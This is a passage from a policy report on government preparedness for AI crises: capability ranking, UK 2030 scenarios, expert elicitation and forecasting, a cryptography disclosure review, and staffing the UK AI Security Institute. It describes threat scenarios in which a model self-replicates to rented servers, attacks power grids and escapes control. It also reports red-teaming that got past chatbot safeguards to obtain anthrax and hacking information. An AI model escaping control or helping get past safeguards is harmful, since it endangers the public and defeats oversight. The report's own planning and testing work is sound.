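The table applies both formulas to three capabilities and four scenarios, using invented ratings. In the first scenario, hackers use AI to disable hospital computers. In the second, terrorists use AI to make and release a pathogen. In the third, a model copies itself to rented servers and attacks several countries' power grids. In the fourth, a self-improving model escapes human control altogether.

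| Capability | Hospitals (S = 1) | Pathogen (S = 2) | Power grids (S = 2) | Escape (S = 3) | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate agencies | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 1, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Restore services | N = 1, E = 3, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 1, X = 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Shut down a model | N = 0, E = 2, X = 3 | Not applicable | N = 1, E = 3, X = 2 | N = 1, E = 3, X = 2 | 2 | 2 |

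Coordination comes first under the no-regret rule because it helps a little in every scenario. The shutdown capability comes last because it is no use once the pathogen has been released, and in the hospital attack it would also cut off thousands of businesses that rely on the same model. Under the insurance rule, the shutdown capability comes first because nothing can replace it in two of the three most severe scenarios. Restoring services scores zero under this rule because the hospital attack isn't severe enough to count, even though the hospitals couldn't do without it.

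A government that can afford only one capability therefore has to decide which kind of failure it fears more. A single rating could also change the ranking. If another rater considered coordination necessary in the power grid attack, coordination would tie with the shutdown capability under the insurance rule.

### What the pilot found

In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious to be. The main exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Under it, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, more than anything else.

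The result for coordination is plausible but not very surprising. Almost any crisis needs someone to organise the response, so a rule that counts scenarios will favour broad capabilities over specialised ones. The result is still useful because coordination requires little spending. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking now which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators would work in an emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already reached similar advice by a quite different method. It worked through three detailed scenarios and recommended a clearer division of responsibilities between US agencies.

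The finding on loss of control is more worrying. Some of these scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitutes. If a single gap can make the whole response fail, ranking capabilities one by one is misleading. A government that built the top six might have little more protection than one that had built none, so it should plan the full set together. The team also judged that governments could not improvise 62% of what these scenarios required, compared with 36% for cyberattacks.

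These results are based on 13 of the 65 capabilities. The authors rated these capabilities themselves, at most twice each, in scenarios they had also chosen. The full table would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations, each needing several judgements from several people. Finding enough experts and combining their views would also take substantial work. Until someone does that work, the method is more useful for the questions it makes officials answer than for its rankings.

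When capabilities have similar scores, governments should usually start with the one that takes longest to build, as in the budget. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

### The 2030 scenarios

Crisis scenarios give little detail about the country in which the crisis happens. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, provides some of that background. It describes five possible futures built from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

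| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few lose their jobs, and safeguards contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, and people stay involved in most work |
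| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Many office workers lose their jobs, and profits go largely abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race, and AI with hidden goals gains control of critical systems |

The scenarios give departments a common set of futures for testing policies, which can expose problems that a register of emergencies would miss. For example, a Treasury plan to pay for retraining by taxing AI companies' profits could work in Augmented Growth but might fail in Transformation Economy, where more people would need retraining and most of the profits would be overseas.

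The office deliberately gives no likelihoods and leaves out any response by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies. It acknowledges that it does not focus explicitly on social effects, and suggests that departments do more work on loneliness, inequality, education and the quality of jobs. It also generally assumes that people will use AI more as it gets better, so a sixth scenario would be needed to cover very capable AI that few people can use, perhaps because governments restrict it.

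Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their crises could happen in at least two of these five futures, sometimes in a weaker form. They conclude that the need for the capabilities is no-regret under the government's own view of the future. That stretches the term, because a crisis that is possible in two futures may be impossible in the other three. Most of the crises could not happen in Slow Burn, so a minister who was confident of that future could reasonably buy much less. Probabilities therefore still matter, even though the method was designed to avoid them.

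### How a list of scenarios can mislead

In the 2000s the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios and used them to work out which capabilities the country needed. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism. If each capability were scored by the number of scenarios in which it helped, one useful only against terrorists would score 12 and one useful only in the other three scenarios would score 3, however often those three happened. The choice of scenarios therefore affects the weight each threat gets, even if nobody assigns weights. Mengesha and colleagues note that the list went on shaping American planning long after the threats had changed.

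Their axes only partly solve this problem. The eight combinations stop a team from filling a class with versions of the same scenario, but someone still has to choose the classes and the axes. Wasil and colleagues picked loss of control, biological weapons and the theft of a model by a foreign power. Mengesha and colleagues included the concentration of power, which could change the ranking considerably. Their preference for the more severe scenario also makes the list favour catastrophes.

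A government can check whether the same capabilities stay on top when it removes one class of scenarios at a time or gives likelier scenarios more weight. Mengesha and colleagues warn that weighting scenarios brings back the problem of predicting which ones are likely. But equal weights are also a judgement, and a strange one if hackers are already attacking ministries while other scenarios remain hypothetical. A government can try several sets of weights without deciding which set is right.

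### Gradual change

Capability-based planning in this form suits emergencies much better than slow social change. Mengesha and colleagues favoured scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm. Their scenario "Winning the AGI Race" lacked an obvious emergency and needed none of the rated capabilities, and they accept that it may not be a problem for crisis response.

Parts of the method would still help a department of work or education. The department could ask whether job losses will be fast or slow, concentrated in a few towns or spread out, and temporary or permanent, which again gives eight scenarios. It could also pair functions with targets, such as "extend unemployment benefit" or "retrain office workers".

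The ratings are harder to transfer. Raters have to find the moment when a well-meaning government would know it should act, and gradual change often has no such moment. Over ten years a government could improvise nearly anything, so almost every capability would count as deployable. Few policies would be strictly necessary, because wage subsidies, shorter working weeks and cash payments can partly replace one another. People also disagree about whether some outcomes, such as a much shorter working life, are harms, and a score for side effects would hide that disagreement.

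The broader methods for deep uncertainty don't have this weakness. Dutch flood planners use them for rising seas, a gradual threat. They choose a first step that keeps later options open, then monitor sea levels. A ministry could similarly start a small retraining programme that can grow quickly, then monitor wages to decide whether to expand it.

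## Getting useful judgements from experts

A preparedness plan depends on ratings, weights and probabilities. For transformative AI, officials must rely mostly on experts' judgement for these, and the answers depend heavily on whom they ask and how.

### Whom to ask

Researchers at the leading AI companies usually know most about what the newest models can do, because they work with these models before outsiders can. But new rules could affect their salaries and, often, the value of their shares. A government can't get this knowledge from people without a conflict of interest, so it should consult these researchers and plan for the conflict.

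People outside AI companies know things that company researchers don't. Academics can check a company's technical claims, although some academics depend on AI companies for grants or computing power. Economists know how earlier technologies changed wages and hiring, and social scientists study how people use new tools in practice. A benefits official knows how long it takes to pay people by hand when the computers fail. A call-centre worker may notice that an employer has stopped replacing people who leave months before it shows up in statistics.

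Few panels include all of these people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a standing panel on AI every month. According to its *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. That mix is sensible for forecasting technology, but a ministry planning emergency benefit payments would need to ask different people.

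Experts on AI can also differ from the public on questions where their expertise helps little. In spring 2026, 58% of the panel's experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Knowing how a model works is little help in predicting how families or magistrates will use it, so a minister shouldn't assume that the public is mistaken.

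A few rules make conflicts of interest easier to manage:

- Before the first meeting, every adviser discloses their employer, shares, grants and any confidentiality agreement with an AI company. An expert who has signed such an agreement may be unable to say what they know.
- Organisers choose people for their knowledge of the question, then check that no employer, funder or school of thought dominates. They don't need to find one opponent for every supporter.
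- People with a financial stake give evidence, but others write the recommendations. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM followed a similar rule on the American automation commission.
- Anyone who disagrees can publish a signed dissent and say what evidence would change their mind.
- The final document gives counts, such as "seven of twelve", instead of "broad agreement".

### Hearings, commissions and standing bodies

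A parliamentary hearing is quick and cheap, and it puts every answer on the public record under the speaker's name. Being on the record also makes witnesses cautious. A company's representative is unlikely to volunteer a weakness in an unreleased model. Politicians also have only a few minutes each, so they can rarely pursue a technical point.

Closed forums let people speak more freely. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought about 80 people to the US Capitol to discuss AGI under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Federation's account of the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), appeared four months later. It names the funder, the Future of Life Institute, and states that individual participants did not necessarily endorse the policy options. It also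 reports that participants "broadly agreed" on several points, but not how many agreed or whether those who disagreed worked for AI companies.

A commission under one prominent leader carries more political weight. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a joint publication of RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) want the president of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report". It would cover how Europe can benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. A lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing would direct a small team. Negele and colleagues want the report finished within about six months and presented to the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet.

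Negele and colleagues take as their model the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Draghi had 11 expert staff and the direct backing of the European Commission's president. One objection is that a year later the EU had fully implemented only 43 of his 383 recommendations, or 11.2%. Negele and colleagues reply that acting without a plan could be worse. They argue that hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres might be wasted if the technology changed, that AGI would affect too many policy areas for departments to work separately, and that technical details could change which policies make sense.

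These are good reasons to study the question before buying data centres, but weaker reasons to delay measures that almost any such report would recommend, such as hiring people who can test models. The six-month deadline also matters because the American automation commission took eighteen months and was losing politicians' attention by the time it reported.

Negele and colleagues also want to shield the lead author from industry pressure while including specialists on the team who currently work at frontier AI companies. These aims are in tension, but both are reasonable, and strict disclosure could reconcile them. The proposal would also let the lead author offer several times normal EU salaries, which might attract good people who no longer work for an AI company.

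Nobody updates a commission's findings after it disbands, but a standing scientific assessment can be revised. Governments started the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and its second edition came out in February 2026. More than 30 people write it under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who has ultimate responsibility for the text. The secretariat comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which also advises ministers directly, and from Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

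Outside specialists review early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues have full discretion over the content, so no government or company can veto a finding. The countries listed as nominating experts include China and India but not the United States, where several leading AI companies are based.

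The International AI Safety Report deals with disagreement partly by describing several plausible futures, such as progress up to 2030 slowing down, continuing at its recent pace or speeding up dramatically. This is more honest than a forced consensus, but it leaves ministers to guess how likely each future is, so the 2026 edition also draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. A disclaimer adds that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any supporting government, so the long list of contributors isn't evidence that they all agree with it.

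Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. This probably helps keep rival countries involved, but someone else has to work out what the findings mean for a budget. They also narrowed the second edition of their report to risks from the most capable AI, partly to complement the UN's scientific panel. The bigger weakness is that the report dates quickly. Within months, AI agents had advanced far beyond what the February edition described.

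Forecasting panels can respond faster because they ask many of the same people for numerical predictions every few weeks. The table compares the main forms and gives rough judgements of their cost.

| Form | Speed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Weeks | Low | Witnesses protect their employers |
| Closed forum | A day, then months to publish | Low | Outsiders can't tell who disagreed |
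| Commission with one strong leader | Six to eighteen months | High | Politicians ignore the recommendations |
| Standing scientific assessment | About a year per edition | High | Findings go out of date |
| Forecasting panel | Weeks per survey, once it exists | Moderate | Precise answers to a question that nobody needed to ask |

A government can combine different ways of consulting experts. It might ask a panel to estimate probabilities, use a closed forum to find out why the estimates differ, and hold a public hearing to make someone defend the resulting policy.

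### Structured elicitation, step by step

The simplest way to get a probability from experts is to put them in a room and ask. This tends to give too much weight to whoever speaks first or has the grandest title. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements, and it usually has six steps:

1. Organisers write a precise question, with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer.
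2. Each expert makes a private estimate, before hearing anyone else's.
3. The experts exchange reasons, preferably without names attached.
4. Each expert revises the estimate privately, or leaves it alone.
5. Organisers combine the estimates by a method they chose in advance.
6. When the answer is known, organisers score everyone.

The first step is to write questions precise enough that people who agree on the facts will also agree on the answer. "Will AI cause a serious cyberattack?" is too vague. A better question would be "Before the end of 2028, will a cyberattack carried out mainly by AI agents stop at least ten British hospitals from admitting emergency patients for 24 hours?" It would also need to name the agency whose findings will decide the answer.

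Asking experts for private estimates first reduces *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. The experts can then learn from each other by exchanging reasons. In the *Delphi method*, they exchange reasons anonymously and revise their estimates over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that Delphi studies can take a long time and that experts can drop out, and that some researchers now use generative AI to speed the studies up.

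Experts may agree at the end of the process because they learned something or just because they got tired of disagreeing. Organisers should therefore keep the first estimates as well as the final ones. Ministers should probably read any argument that greatly changed an expert's estimate, such as one that moved a sceptic from 2% to 15%.

### Combining and scoring the estimates

Suppose five experts put the chance of a certain AI crisis at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. Their *mean* is 21%, and their *median*, or middle estimate, is 10%. A third way to combine the estimates is the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by the probability that it won't happen, *p* / (1 − *p*), so the five estimates become odds of about 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.429 and 1.5. Multiplying these odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.150, which converts back to a probability of 0.150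 / 1.150, or about 13%.

The table shows how the three results change if one expert becomes more extreme.

| Method | Original estimates | Lowest estimate is 0.02% instead of 2% | Highest estimate is 90% instead of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 6% | 18% |

The mean of the experts' estimates treats each expert as equally likely to be the one who is right. This makes sense if they hold rival theories, but one very worried expert can raise the result a lot. The median makes sense if extreme estimates are probably errors, but it ignores an outlier who knows something important. The geometric mean of odds treats the estimates as separate readings of the same underlying probability, and gives great weight to anyone who is nearly certain. A single estimate of 0% would make the combined estimate 0%, whatever the other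 experts thought.

These differences can change a decision. Under the least optimistic assumptions, the £0.7 billion preparation was worthwhile only if the probability of the crisis was above 7%. With the original estimates, all three methods give a probability above 7%. If the most sceptical expert had said 0.02%, only the geometric mean of odds would have fallen below 7%. Officials who choose a method after seeing the estimates can therefore choose the result. They should also show ministers all five estimates, because a single figure of 13% doesn't show that two experts think the crisis fairly likely and three don't.

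The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is each forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards experts for reporting what they believe. An expert who believes the chance is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 by saying so, 0.10 by saying 0% to sound calm, and 0.13 by saying 30% to get attention. But the score is poor at distinguishing between forecasts of rare disasters. If the disaster doesn't happen, an expert who forecast 1% scores 0.0001 and one who forecast 0.1% scores 0.000001. Their forecasts differ tenfold, but it would take a very large number of questions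 to show which expert was better.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records on earlier questions. Of the tournament's 172 questions, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 to have known answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

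| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its actual score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

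If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts' estimate gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' gets 0.95. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. However, these four misses are closer to one mistake than to four, because they all resulted from the same fast progress in language models.

The forecasters greatly overestimated how cheap clean hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Officials therefore have some reason to suspect that forecasts underestimate the pace of AI progress, but they shouldn't apply the same correction to every technology.

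Two other results are more useful for organising advice. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, which helped the simple rules. Even so, it takes almost no effort to print a trend line next to an expert estimate and ask the experts to explain the difference.

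The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term catastrophe, so a government can't settle the argument about human extinction by checking who best predicted short-term results such as test scores.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's newer project, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Asking the same people again helps show whether they have changed their minds or the survey has reached different people. Experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of AI's importance by 2040. Experts in the spring survey gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040.

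Some expert forecasts soon looked too cautious. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. The best agents were often finishing a day's work by autumn, so 2030 looks too late, although they may not have reached 80% reliability.

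AI also progressed quickly in mathematics. In late summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast for the 2030s can go out of date before a government has spent the budget it based on that forecast.

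Forecasts of AGI need especially careful reading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a median date of 2061 from a survey published in 2018 and 2047 from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. It leaves open whether experts were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The definition of AGI also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding one, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

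The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. This is approximate because both figures are medians across many people, but it is far more useful for setting a budget than "experts expect AGI in 2050". A one-in-five chance within 13 years is enough to justify a good deal of preparation, even before correcting for the panel's record of underestimating AI.

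### The lattice cryptography review

Some questions need expert answers sooner than a monthly survey can provide them. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately sent several outside cryptographers results that an internal version of its Claude model had found about *lattice cryptography*, which protects information using mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had based several new standards on lattice cryptography because mathematicians expect it to withstand future quantum computers. A practical attack would have undermined the move to these standards, which governments and companies had already begun.

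Rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older, widely used form of encryption (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Meanwhile, 21 cryptographers from universities, research institutes and companies formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, announced the group and then had to explain that it was independent of the company (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). At that point the group's website promised a statement but didn't explain how the group chose incidents or whether it had any formal authority. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that announcing a group meant to give calm advice ironically fed the speculation.

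The cryptographers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November, the same day Anthropic published its papers. They concluded that the main result, a new quantum attack, did not threaten the standards in practice. The attack's running time is roughly *n* raised to the power of poly(*k*) × log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured block, *k* is the number of blocks and poly(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed, this grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, which makes the exponent larger. Attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number that is itself vastly larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

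CIRG's members did not promise safety, because they expected researchers to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would matter in practice. They advised organisations to continue the migration, use the highest security level they could support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and make each scheme easy to replace. They also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. Governments need this information to decide which systems to trust, but companies have less reason to publicise failed attacks than successful ones.

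Other experts could check the work because Anthropic had published it. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, reached the same main conclusion a day later. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its new standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster, starting with the most critical systems. This official judgement came three days after publication and seventeen days after Anthropic first approached the cryptographers.

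The review was fast because the experts had early access and a narrow question that mathematics could answer. They used AI models to help estimate how much computation the attack would require, and they called their assessment "initial" so that they could correct it without embarrassment. It was harder for outsiders to judge whether the review was independent. The members included specialists in lattice cryptography, who knew the most about the subject but perhaps had professional reasons to hope that it would withstand the attack. The public list of members included their affiliations but no information about grants, shares or confidentiality agreements.

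The disclosure of a separate set of discoveries went much less smoothly. According to *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US security agencies revealed on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed findings affecting some encryption already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but didn't name the systems affected. NIST's statement the next day didn't clear this up. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) objects that the statement named no algorithms and seemed to cover only the lattice results that Anthropic had already published.

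Soghoian understood that the better-informed experts had agreed to secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. Other specialists had to guess from the wording of official guidance. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their message. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the two companies issued a joint statement playing down any immediate danger to the public but still recommending a faster migration.

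Secrecy may have been justified, because naming a weakness before anyone can fix it helps attackers. But the government could still have said clearly that the lattice review did not cover the private findings, and explained who was assessing them and when it would next report. Soghoian wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST as the government's public voice. Some details would probably have to stay secret until organisations had replaced the weak systems.

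A government can do most of this before the next discovery. It can recruit reviewers in several fields, collect their disclosures, agree with companies on early access and decide who will speak in public. Reviewers could then start work the day a company calls, and the public would already know the group existed.

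## Building expertise inside government

The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results could judge whether the mathematics was sound, but they had no authority to make a bank or a ministry change its encryption, and they worked from what the company had chosen to send them. A government needs its own officials who can check a company's claims against the company's wishes, read intelligence that outside academics are not allowed to see, and draft an order that a minister can lawfully sign the same night.

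Outside advice is also hard to use without some expertise inside government. If two consultancies disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an official who has never tested a model has little basis for choosing between them except how confident each one sounds.

An expert office needs a responsible minister, technical staff, and the pay and hiring rules to attract such staff. It needs computing power, access to unreleased models and legal power to demand information. It also needs a protected channel for whistleblowers and a quick route to the head of government. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has good staff and usually good access, but no regulatory power.

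### A minister and a chain of command

Governments often split responsibility for AI between the science, business, interior and defence ministries, so each can assume that another is dealing with a warning. Andy Burnham tried to fix this in July 2026, the month he became prime minister, through changes set out in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Responsibility for AISI moved from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, began attending cabinet. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the covid pandemic, became chair of a new AI taskforce and reports directly to Burnham.

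Officials modelled the AI taskforce on the one that bought Britain's covid vaccines. The comparison is slightly flattering, because the AI taskforce's goals are broader and harder to measure. The vaccine taskforce had one kind of product to buy, and anyone could count the doses. The AI taskforce has to transform public services and increase economic growth, and it shares an office with the institute that looks for AI's risks.

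The chain of command is also unclear. The taskforce reports to Narayan, who also leads it, and to the head of the civil service, while Vallance bypasses both of them when reporting. Vallance also chairs a growth scheme for the area between Oxford and Cambridge. This may not matter in ordinary times, but officials should know whom to contact first in an emergency.

Attending cabinet helps Narayan, because that is where ministers argue about budgets and bills. But he signed a letter to MPs in September as a minister of state, one rank below the secretaries of state who run departments. If the health or energy secretary disagrees with him, he needs Burnham's support to win.

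### Hiring people who could earn far more

AISI had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its staff came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its *red team*, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, got one chatbot to explain how to make anthrax at home. The team also took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and get hacking tips from it. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and tells the companies so they can fix them. Officials who only read the companies' own reports would probably have missed many of these gaps.

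AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. US federal salaries are normally capped at just under $200,000, although agencies can get permission to pay more for a few critical posts and can borrow academics from universities.

No government will match AI companies' pay, but narrowing the gap would be cheap. Doubling AISI's top salary for fifty specialists would cost about £7 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, or about 1.5% of the £500 million that Britain's latest Budget provided for AI testing and cyber defences. The difficulty is political, because few ministers want to defend paying testers in their twenties more than the prime minister.

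Faster hiring might help as much as higher pay. Someone with an offer from an AI company won't wait six months for a panel interview and a security clearance. A government can give candidates a practical test early, let recruits start on unclassified work while they wait for clearance, and offer two- or three-year terms to people who see the job as a "tour of duty".

Recruits from the AI industry often own shares in AI companies. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who cofounded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Requiring everyone to sell will put some good people off. A blind trust is less strict, but it doesn't help much if the official knows that it is full of AI shares.

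### Computing power and unreleased models

Testers need a lot of computing power. AISI's experts used an algorithm that sent the chatbot thousands of prompts to get past its refusals on anthrax. AISI can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. A government with its own machines can also run freely downloadable models without a company watching, which matters if the test questions contain classified information.

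Officials can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. This arrangement worked well in April 2026, when AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The arrangement failed in September, when Anthropic did not give AISI its next version, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. At first this looked like the company's own choice. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

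Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That aim is sensible, but it meant Britain had to wait for access to the models.

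Narayan lobbied against the request, and on 12 October he announced that AISI would keep its early access. He said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. When asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

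### Does AISI depend too much on goodwill?

MPs had already been warning about this weakness. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the government later told the committee it would put the institute on a statutory footing.

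Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came out. The committee praised AISI's work but listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any right to test models or power to halt their deployment. Under voluntary cooperation, nobody has to act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

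Asked in the House of Lords in October 2025 about giving AISI binding powers, Baroness Lloyd said existing regulators should regulate most AI where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. That is reasonable for a bank's chatbot, but a financial regulator can't inspect an unreleased model in San Francisco.

A stronger reply is that AISI has gained a lot from companies' goodwill. Companies get free testing by experts, and they may be more open with researchers than with inspectors who can fine them. The committee itself accepts that most advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. In September, the White House asked for the delay, so if British law had required access, Anthropic would have had to choose which government to disobey.

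Parliament could still make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Companies that want British customers would probably accept this, though some might release their models in Britain later than elsewhere. The condition would not cover models that a company uses only internally. If AI is helping to build its successors, those may be the models AISI most needs to see. AISI will still depend on companies' goodwill for access to them unless the United States passes a law of its own.

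### Information and whistleblowers

Even when AISI can test a model, its researchers aren't told how the company trained it. Outside evaluators sometimes learn more but can't always publish it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, raised an example with the prime minister at a hearing on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may have protected security or trade secrets. If officials had a legal right to the full text, they could read it in private and tell the public whether the redactions had hidden anything important.

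According to the Prime Minister's Office, a bill the government plans to pass would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious cyberattacks to the government within 24 hours, and would also cover data centres. But the bill is about attacks on services. The business committee also wants mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which could include a model escaping a test without disrupting anything.

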